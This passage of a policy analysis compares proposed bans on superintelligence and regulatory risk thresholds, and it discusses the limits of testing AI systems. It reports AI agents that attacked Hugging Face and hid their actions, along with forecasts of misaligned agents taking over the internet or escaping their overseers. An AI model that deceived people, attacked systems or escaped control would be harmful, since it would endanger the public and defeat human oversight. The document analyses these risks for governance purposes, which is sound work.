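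MIRI's draft would therefore stop new training at a scale that a company outside the leading group had already passed by early 2025. The best models in legal use would be old ones, at least until developers learned to match them with less computation. To prevent such progress from leading to superintelligence within the limit, the draft also bars research that advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect.

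MIRI's draft is the most restrictive of the three texts for ordinary developers, because neither precautions nor approval would be enough to permit large training runs. The British bill would let a company use any amount of computing power if it took the right precautions, and the American bill would let it resume large training runs once it had approval.

### Aguirre's narrower proposal

Aguirre would bar only systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving taxi is autonomous, but it can do only one job. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may outperform every biologist at that task without being general or autonomous. An assistant that answers questions on any subject but waits for a person to direct each step is general and intelligent, with little autonomy. All of these would remain legal, and companies could make them much better. The proposal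 exempts them because it rests on Aguirre's argument that people cannot keep control of agents with all three properties.

Autonomy, however, is fairly easy to add. A programmer can turn an assistant into an agent by giving it tools and a short program that keeps feeding its results back with an instruction to continue. Companies already sell models that work this way for hours. If a regulator judged only the product as sold, any customer with modest skills could assemble the forbidden combination. If the regulator treated every general and intelligent model as potentially autonomous, the proposal would cover many of the assistants it was meant to spare. The American summary takes the second approach with its phrase about systems that someone can "easily" modify.

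### Four systems under the four proposals

The table applies each proposal to the same four systems. The last is a hypothetical model that chooses and runs AI experiments on its own to produce a better model.

| System | UK bill | US bill | MIRI's draft | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current frontier assistant | Leaves its use alone. Restricts training that improves hacking or the other listed skills. | Leaves the released version in use, but forbids changes during the pause if training took 10²⁵ operations or more. Unclear whether it is a forbidden precursor. | Leaves it in use. Bans training a new model above 10²⁴ operations. | Leaves it alone while people direct each step. Unclear when it works as an agent. |
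| Narrow protein-structure model | Leaves it alone. | Leaves it alone below 10²⁵ operations. Unclear if it could help to design a biological weapon. | Leaves it alone below 10²² operations, monitors training up to 10²⁴ and bans it above that. | Leaves it alone. |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Leaves its use alone. Restricts work in Britain that improves the listed skills. | Does not pause it. Unclear whether it is a forbidden precursor. | Leaves existing copies in use. Bans training it again from scratch. | Leaves it alone while people direct each step. |
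| Future automated AI researcher | Bans work on it, unless a person approves each main stage of its research in advance. | Bans it as a precursor if it can improve itself, on HK01's account. | Bans training it above 10²⁴ operations. Below that, the research limits would probably apply. | Bans it if it is general. Unclear if it can do nothing but AI research. |

The protein model gets different treatment because a compute limit applies regardless of what a model is for. A very large biology model could exceed MIRI's limit while posing no risk of superintelligence, and a small one could help design a weapon while staying far below it. The British bill's test is whether the system can develop weapons independently, which a program that only predicts shapes cannot do. The American bill may also cover a system that helps a person develop them, since Roll Call describes the relevant trait as the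 capacity to "uplift" weapon design.

The proposals come closest to agreeing on the automated researcher, which is also where a ban differs most from pacing. Casar singled out recursive self-improvement when presenting the American bill. Amodei wants to slow it down rather than ban it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposals of 30 November include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

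Under the British condition, AI systems can write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results without becoming an accelerant, provided that people approve the plan for each stage in advance. That would suit a company whose engineers direct the research and leave the execution to models, but not one that wants thousands of agents to work overnight on ideas the agents generate. Approval does not guarantee that people understand much of the research, because an engineer can approve a long plan without reading it, and the bill does not require the approver to be able to follow the work.

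### Definitions that apply too late or too early

An outcome definition may not help until it is too late, because nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the army and the police by letting it try. Simulated attacks on copies of government networks would give some evidence, but a court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the clearest proof would be a successful real attack, which the law is meant to prevent.

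The British wording avoids part of this difficulty because it covers a system that "can" cause serious damage, even if it hasn't yet done so. The precursor offences avoid more of it, because they apply to skills that evaluators already measure, and the Home Secretary can intervene when a skill is only approaching a dangerous level. The objection that a ban would come too late therefore fails against this bill, but only because its restrictions start much earlier, at a stage where they affect the security company and the online shop.

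Capability definitions have the opposite fault if they describe systems that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this charge against the American bill, citing the sponsors' own statements about what current AI can do. The charge is strong for precursors. When Sanders announced the bill, he cited the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), over a thousand agents took part while looking for answers to a task, and they tried to hide their actions. The reported list of precursor characteristics includes both unauthorised cyberattacks and deception, so on a literal reading the models behind those agents are already precursors.

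Whether existing models also meet the definition of superintelligence depends on the wording. Under "match or exceed" and "a broad range", they plausibly do, since a frontier assistant can write, translate, program and do mathematics at least as well as most people. Under "exceeds" and "most domains", it depends on which people the model must exceed and how one counts domains. If the standard is an average adult and the domains are those of office work, some current models may well qualify. They do not qualify if the standard is the best expert in each field, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. None of the published descriptions of the bill specifies the standard.

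Tom's Guide concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That is a fair reading of the sponsors' aims, and Casar's remarks support it. But individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, so developers need to know before training starts whether the finished model will be legal. The drafters could make this clear by specifying the comparison group and the tests, and by stating whether a company may keep a model after removing a forbidden trait.

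A compute limit gives a developer that certainty, but the number of operations doesn't measure a model's abilities or behaviour. All three texts therefore combine methods. The British bill has suppliers track computing power, the American bill uses a compute threshold for its pause, and MIRI limits research as well as training.

### What would end each ban

The 2025 Statement sets two conditions for lifting a prohibition, scientific consensus and strong public support, but neither bill contains them. Sanders describes the American ban as permanent. The British bill has no end date and no procedure for lifting the prohibition, so Parliament would have to repeal or amend the law to end the ban.

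Proof that a superintelligence was safe would not help a defendant under the British bill either. In deciding whether a developer was reckless, a court would consider any extra precautions except those meant to manage the risks "arising from" a superintelligence rather than prevent its development. The court would count filtering hacking techniques out of the training data in the developer's favour, but not a method for making a superintelligence obey people, however well it worked.

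Evidence of safety has more influence on the temporary measures. The American pause ends when the new department is ready and has issued its rules, regardless of what researchers have learned about control by then. After that, each advanced system would need approval, and its developer would presumably have to show that it was safe. MIRI's draft is the closest of the three to the Statement, since it would prevent the creation of superintelligence only until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. A legislature that wanted the Statement's version would have to specify who decides that the experts agree, and on what evidence.

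## Who should have to prove what: arguments for and against a ban

The evidence a legislature should ask for depends on who has to produce it. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, told the prime minister that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. That finding is a reason to stop developers if they must prove that their systems are safe, but it does little to justify restrictions if governments must first prove danger, because the institute did not say that the techniques would fail.

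The side that bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is poor. A drug company may not sell a medicine until it has shown a regulator that the medicine is safe and works. Anyone may publish ordinary software, and the authorities step in only if it does harm. People who want to ban superintelligence would treat it like a medicine and set a very high standard of proof, while most of their opponents would treat it more like ordinary software.

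### Developers must show safety first

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they can still build a safe system after a government wrongly delays it, but nobody can learn from the mistake if the government allows a system that kills everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. It predicts that such a system would pursue goals and that those goals would be wrong. It also sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, where people might still be able to correct the system. In the board game Go, for example, AI went in one year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

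In an essay for the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti adds that there is "no technical solution in sight" for keeping control of AI vastly more capable than people. He argues that even if one scientist found a solution, another company or country could build an unsafe system, so the prohibition has to apply to everyone. He thinks governments could enforce it because nearly all advanced chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But he warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

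In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Philip Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, responds to the objection that governments would never agree to one by citing the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, which countries negotiated despite deep mistrust. Those treaties support his claim that rivals can agree, but they are less useful for deciding who should have to prove what, because governments had already seen what the weapons do. Hunt also credits Britain with regulating in vitro fertilisation before the technology had fully arrived, but Parliament legislated in 1990, twelve years after the birth of the first baby conceived that way, and so had experience to draw on.

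Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a ban that held back that work would lead to many deaths. Advocates of a ban can reply that humanity would survive the delay and much medical research does not require superintelligence.

### Governments must show danger first

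David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar" and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, said in June 2026 that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent AI catastrophe. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said he was open to evidence but opposed an approval system like the one for medicines. He put the American lead over China at six to nine months, so every month of delay mattered. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar argument against a moratorium in September.

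The difficulty with this position is that the companies hold most of the evidence. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and Amodei and Altman called for slower development, Sacks told them "I don't see what you see in the lab" and that they should slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. A government that waits for proof of danger but cannot see into the laboratories relies on the companies to report against their own interest. It could look for proof itself, but the US counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

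In a reply to Miotti, also in Persuasion, a veteran programmer disputes the danger itself, arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity on which machines could overtake people. The critic sees AI that writes AI as only the latest step in a long history of programs that translate instructions into code, and expects self-improvement to level off, as nearly all processes do. The critic also dismisses as preposterous the idea that a system would develop its own goals and decide to exterminate humanity.

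The point about intelligence is sound, but a ban does not need a single scale. The test in the British bill is whether a system could defeat the authorities, which depends on particular abilities. The history of programming languages is less persuasive, because a compiler translates a design that a person has already made, whereas AI systems increasingly contribute to the research itself. Self-improvement may well level off, but it would still be dangerous if it levelled off above the point where people can keep control. Nobody has seen an AI system try to exterminate anyone, but the agents in the July incident attacked targets that no one had asked them to.

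The critic's argument about benefits is harder to answer. An AI system that can design a deadly virus might also design a universal vaccine, and similar systems might help against asteroids, climate change or the collapse of food supplies. A ban would take away those tools. Hunt and Miotti respond that useful AI would continue, but this is only partly true of the existing proposals. The British bill would restrict training that improves a system's ability to develop biological weapons, and some of the same knowledge is also used to develop vaccines.

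In the same essay, however, the critic calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. Requiring approval would put part of the burden of proof on developers, so the critic and Miotti disagree mostly about how much developers should have to prove and whether any evidence could be enough.

### Slow down without stopping

Amodei rejects a ban because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain their models, so he objects to treating it as fixed. Slowing down gives them time to do that work. Altman agrees, and said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Boak,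 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

Miotti argues that slowing down does nothing about the extinction threat. He is right if nobody is close to knowing how to control a superintelligence, because two extra years would then only postpone the disaster. But he also fears, in the same essay, that better algorithms will soon make a ban impossible to monitor. If pacing slowed work on those algorithms, governments would have longer to agree on a ban. Pacing could also make a ban less likely, though, if it persuaded politicians that the companies had the problem under control.

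Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, finds Amodei's third reason the weakest because Amodei asserts that companies can build AI safely without explaining why he believes it, or why Anthropic would notice in time if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound every relevant country and company. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so his answer would show how much weight he puts on the other two reasons. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

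Pacing could let rivals catch up. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but if Sacks is right that the American lead is six to nine months, the United States would lose it by slowing down that much on its own. Amodei's answer is to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement with its government. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes.

### What odds would justify going ahead?

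A small model helps to show what these people disagree about. Suppose that going ahead brings a benefit *B* if all goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability *p*. Holding back brings neither. On average, going ahead is then worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*, which is positive only if

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

If the loss is a thousand times the benefit, the limit is 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

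Published estimates of the danger are far higher. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. MIRI quotes Hinton as once giving 10% over twenty years and another time more than 50%, with no period stated. These are opinions, and the gap between Hinton's two figures shows how loosely he holds them. But for going ahead to be the better choice in the model, an estimate of 10% would have to be a hundred times too high, or *L* would have to be no more than nine times *B*, which is hard to believe if *L* is the death of everyone.

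The model so far assumes that holding back is safe. Sacks, Trump and the critic in Persuasion all deny this, the first two because of China and the critic because of pandemics and asteroids. Let *h* be the probability of an equally bad catastrophe that going ahead would prevent. Holding back then costs *hL* on average, and going ahead is better if

*p* < (*B* + *hL*) / (*B* + *L*).

When *L* is very large, this means roughly that a new system must remove more danger than it adds. In the table, *L* is always a thousand times *B*, and the other numbers are invented for illustration.

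| What happens if the developer holds back | *h* | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad | 0 | 0.1% |
| Humanity faces a 1% risk from pandemics and asteroids that the system would have removed | 1% | 1.1% |
| A rival has a 50% chance of building its own system, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, unless the developer gets there first | 5% | 5.1% |
| The same rival builds with the same odds whether or not the developer gets there first | 0 | 0.1% |
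| A treaty cuts the rival's chance of building from 50% to 5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

A dangerous rival justifies taking more risk only if building first would stop that rival. Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" assumes that it would. If the rival still finishes its own system a few months later, there are two dangerous systems instead of one. Miotti argues that a superintelligence threatens every country no matter who builds it, which would make *p* high for the winner too. The last row shows why he asks for an international ban instead of a purely American one. A treaty would remove much of the reason for racing, but only if it worked.

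Amodei mainly disputes *p*, which he thinks careful work can make very small. Even modest progress on safety would justify slowing down. If a two-year delay loses 5% of the benefit, then with the same *L* it is worthwhile if it reduces *p* by as little as 0.005 percentage points. But if those two years cut the risk from 10% to 5%, going ahead afterwards would still not be worth the risk unless *h* were about as high. Pacing therefore needs a rule for what to do if the risk is still too high when the extra time runs out. Amodei's promise to stop is such a rule, but it depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

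### Companies as judges of their own safety

The people who know the most about *p* work for companies that profit from a low estimate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the industry should not shape its own regulation. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has boasted of a possible market worth $30 trillion. In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Karpf compares outside monitoring without government enforcement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which collapsed in a fraud scandal in 2001.

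The decision model strengthens this objection. A company keeps a good part of *B*, but it cannot lose more than it owns, while *L* falls on everyone. It can therefore rationally accept a risk that the public should refuse. Sacks thinks the market limits this problem, because companies face huge claims for damages if their products enable a serious cyberattack. The threat of such claims gives a company a real incentive to prevent accidents it could survive and pay for, but no protection against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

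Karpf wrote in September, and part of his case has since weakened. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's November essay as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In the same essay, Amodei asked for legislation that would let states go further and would not shield companies from liability. OpenAI has also shown that a company can stop on its own for a while, by pausing training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-September. Neither pause fully answers Karpf, because OpenAI decided when to stop and could decide when to resume.

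Critics of pacing have interests too. Aidan Gomez, who called the companies' plan "a cartel by any other name", runs Cohere, a smaller competitor. Jensen Huang, who accused AI companies of stirring up fear to sell security products, was then running Nvidia, which sells those companies chips. Suspicion about either side's motives cannot settle whether the danger is real, but it is a good reason to let someone without a stake in the answer decide. A House of Commons committee has proposed one way to do this, which the Society for Computers & Law summarises in *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator could demand independent proof of safety claims and pause dangerous training.

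### Evidence about a system that nobody may build

Independent judges would still need evidence to assess. If developers must show that people can control a superintelligence before they may build one, they cannot get that evidence by testing one.

Amodei thinks this problem would have made a pause useless in 2023, because studying the alignment of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine" for such research. On this view, a pause is most useful when models are capable enough to misbehave in informative ways but not yet capable enough for their misbehaviour to be disastrous.

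His argument leaves out that people could have used a pause in 2023 to set up regulators and negotiate agreements, neither of which requires a clever model. Amodei himself counts more time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now. His reasoning could also justify putting off a pause indefinitely, because a developer in 2028 could compare the models of 2026 to bacteria and ask to build one more generation.

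The argument does not count against a ban today, though, because models worth studying already exist. Even MIRI's draft agreement would leave current models in use, so researchers could study them for years.

The more serious problem is that those studies may not apply to stronger systems. If a model never breaks out of a simulated company network, it may be well behaved or simply unable to break out. Researchers can tell which only if the model is able to break out. For a superintelligence, the equivalent ability is defeating the people who oversee it, and by the time they saw it do that, they might not be able to respond.

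Researchers can test how well they predict the behavior of stronger systems from weaker ones by studying several small models, writing down how a larger one will behave, and then checking. Under a ban, they could do this with models that already exist. Repeated success would support a prediction about the next small step beyond today's models, and repeated failure would be a strong argument against taking that step. But even a long record of correct predictions about systems that people can control would not show that such predictions will hold for systems that might escape control.

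A ban that lifts only after direct tests of a superintelligence is therefore permanent. To make the ban conditional, legislators would have to accept indirect evidence, such as mathematical proofs and predictions based on weaker systems, and some risk that this evidence is misleading. MIRI and Miotti would presumably hold that evidence to a much higher standard than Amodei would. Sacks's approach avoids the problem by letting developers build first, but the evidence would then become available only once the danger was already present.

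### Where governments stood in late 2026

No major government had endorsed a ban by early December 2026. The British government came closest to accepting the argument for one. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that recursive self-improvement was bringing AI close to a "dangerous tipping point". But his government had already declined to support Alex Sobel's bill, which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked him to back (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

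Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds explained the government's reason in early December without claiming that the danger is unproven. He said that no single country could legislate the risk away, because frontier development happens in the United States and then, after a delay, in China. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* also reports his fear that Britain could lose access to the best models if a law forced companies to allow independent tests. In terms of the decision model, he thinks that a British ban would give up benefits and leave the danger from abroad unchanged. This is a fair objection to a ban that applies only in Britain, but Sobel's bill would also require ministers to seek an international one.

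Burnham wants an international agreement of a different kind, a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
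- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third principles would put some of the burden of proof on developers, but the announcement contains no prohibition or penalty. The leaders are due to meet in November 2027. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, so on his estimate the agreement could come too late. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the summit.

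The White House, at least in public, puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Vice President JD Vance said companies asking for regulation reminded him of a Trojan horse (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

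In practice the administration has been less permissive. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models because of the models' hacking abilities, which forced the company to switch them off for a time. It has also agreed on voluntary safety measures with six companies. Trump told CBS News in November that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the country in "a deep second position", according to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

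China's leader, Xi Jinping, says that AI should be "always under human control" and has called for more laws, monitoring and emergency planning. But a foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the American proposals to slow down by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" because it combined an appeal for cooperation with continued limits on chip sales to China. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation would even look like on those terms. The same question applies to Miotti's plan, because it would use Western control of the chip supply to enforce a ban.

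In September the two countries agreed to smaller steps: a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers anything like an arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

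## How much risk is acceptable, and how much testing can show

To decide whether to allow an AI system, a regulator needs both an estimate of its danger and a limit to compare that estimate with. Aviation and nuclear regulators publish numerical limits, whereas AI companies and the EU mostly use words like "acceptable". Whoever sets a numerical limit also needs a way to show that a system meets it, and testing alone cannot show failure rates nearly as low as those regulators demand of airliners.

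### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

A failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour under US guidance, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Aviation Administration published this figure in 1988 and kept it when it rewrote the guidance in 2024. Its regulations also forbid designs in which any single failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing.

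The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident records. Regulators found about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they set a limit of one serious accident per ten million flight-hours from all system failures combined. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could cause such an accident, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight-hours.

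In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per year is "unacceptable" and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation sets stricter thresholds for accidents that kill 100 people or more: one in 100,000 and one in 10 million per year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has held since 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face.

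Estimates of the risk from AI are far above these limits. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade, the bottom of Hubinger's range, is about 1% per year. That is a hundred times the British limit on the risk a nuclear plant may impose on one person, and everyone would face it at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues call accepting such odds "wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks" in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out MIRI's draft agreement. The comparison is fair, though Hubinger's figure covers the whole AI field and the nuclear limits apply to one site. To apply a total limit to AI, a regulator would have to divide it among companies and models, as the aviation regulators divided theirs among failures.

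### "As low as reasonably practicable"

In Britain, the operator must meet the upper limit and also reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule known as ALARP. In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a nuclear plant has a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people. Over 40 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.04. A safety system that halves the risk would prevent 0.02 expected deaths. That benefit is worth £40,000 if preventing one death is worth £2 million, roughly the value British officials use. If a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it is more than ten times the benefit, the operator must buy the system at £300,000 but may refuse it at £3 million.

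The same arithmetic is much more demanding when everyone alive could die. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives out of eight billion, worth £16 billion. A developer under this rule would have to accept a delay that cost £16 billion if it reduced the risk by that much. That £16 billion would include the value of any lives lost because of the delay. It would be hard to show that the delay had reduced the risk by the required amount.

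### What AI companies have adopted

A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which a company or regulator will not go ahead. AI companies have mostly defined capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed this out, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still found existing thresholds "largely qualitative and/or capability-based."

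A capability is only one part of a risk. Suppose a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and 100 people a year try to use it for that. If its safeguards fail 1% of the time, and one in 1,000 of the people who get past them succeeds, the chance of an attack is about 0.1% per year. If anyone can download the model and remove the safeguards, the chance is nearly 10% per year, although the model's capability is the same.

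*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that none paired a severity of harm with the probability of it that the company would accept. xAI came closest on severity, specifying more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from misuse, but it had no equivalent for loss of control. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attempts to bypass them that succeed.

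The leading companies have since revised their policies without stating what probability of harm they would accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI estimates the probability of several such harms, but it will deploy a model if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which it does not quantify. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses the term "acceptable level", and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

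Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks for a "strong argument" that a model will not cause various kinds of catastrophe. Its numbers describe capabilities rather than levels of risk. For example, it calls for stronger precautions if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Until 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise, reasoning that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it has a clear lead over its competitors.

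| Rule | Severity of harm | Accepted probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear power | Death of an individual | At most one in 10,000 per year, and lower where reasonably practicable |
| OpenAI | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion from one incident | "Acceptable levels" |
| Google | "Severe harm" | "Acceptable level" |
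| Anthropic | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | "Reliably low" |
| xAI in 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion, for misuse only | None stated |

Some companies also judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Google counts it in a model's favour if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But it can hide a large increase over many releases. If each of ten releases adds 10% to the existing risk, the total rises to 2.6 times its starting level. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a European transport rule that compares a new system with the existing state of the art, which works well for railways because existing railways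 are already safe.

### The EU's risk-acceptance step

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to comply with the EU's AI Act. It makes the decision to go ahead a separate step:

1. For each large-scale risk, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It may add estimates of the risk, and at least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities.
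2. The company explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that method is sound.
3. It applies the tiers with a safety margin, because tests may underestimate a model, its abilities may grow after the assessment, and people may get around its safeguards.
4. It proceeds with development, sale or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
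5. Before releasing the model, it sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

The code does not set a maximum probability or a size for the safety margin. One company could treat a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe as acceptable and another could insist on one in a billion, and both could follow every step. The written justification is still better than a bare promise because it gives officials reasoning to challenge. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an edition of the same text with a statement by the experts who led the drafting, suggests that challenging this reasoning is practical, because those experts expected the obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

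### A proposed cap on catastrophe

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has described a stricter system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses figures from the group's worked example, in which three companies developing at full speed for 18 months create a 75% probability of catastrophe, and the assessments and caps reduce it to about 40%. These numbers are the forecasters' judgements, not measurements. If the risk at full speed were 25%, the same proportional cut in the underlying hazard would reduce it to 10%.

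Even 10% would be unacceptable in any industry in the table. The example shows that a cap can greatly reduce a risk without making it small. If the cap applies to each company separately, the total risk can still grow with the number of companies. If each is allowed to impose a 1% risk and the risks are independent, three companies together could impose about 3% and ten nearly 10%.

### How many clean trials a limit requires

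Suppose testers run a system *n* times, the runs are independent, and each has the same unknown probability *p* of failing. The chance that no run fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean record, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which such a record would still have had a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

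*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the testers can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is probably below one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one fails. In the table, each trial takes an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time for one copy | Time for 1,000 copies |
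|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12.5 days | 1 hour |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing software long enough to establish the reliability expected in aircraft is impossible in practice. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They also calculated that if testers start with no idea of the failure rate, and the software then runs for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of another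 thousand.

Airliners nevertheless carry a great deal of software. Regulators require its design, review and checking to be more rigorous when a failure would be more serious, but they do not ask for a measured failure rate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise argues that whole aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the case for their safety. It criticises AI developers for relying too heavily on the absence of bad behaviour in a finished model.

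### Why the rule is too generous for AI

AI is easier to test at scale than aircraft because a company can run a million copies of a model at once. At $10 per trial, three million trials would cost $30 million, which the largest companies could afford. But the 3/*n* rule assumes independent trials of an unchanging system under real-use conditions, and AI evaluations usually violate all three assumptions.

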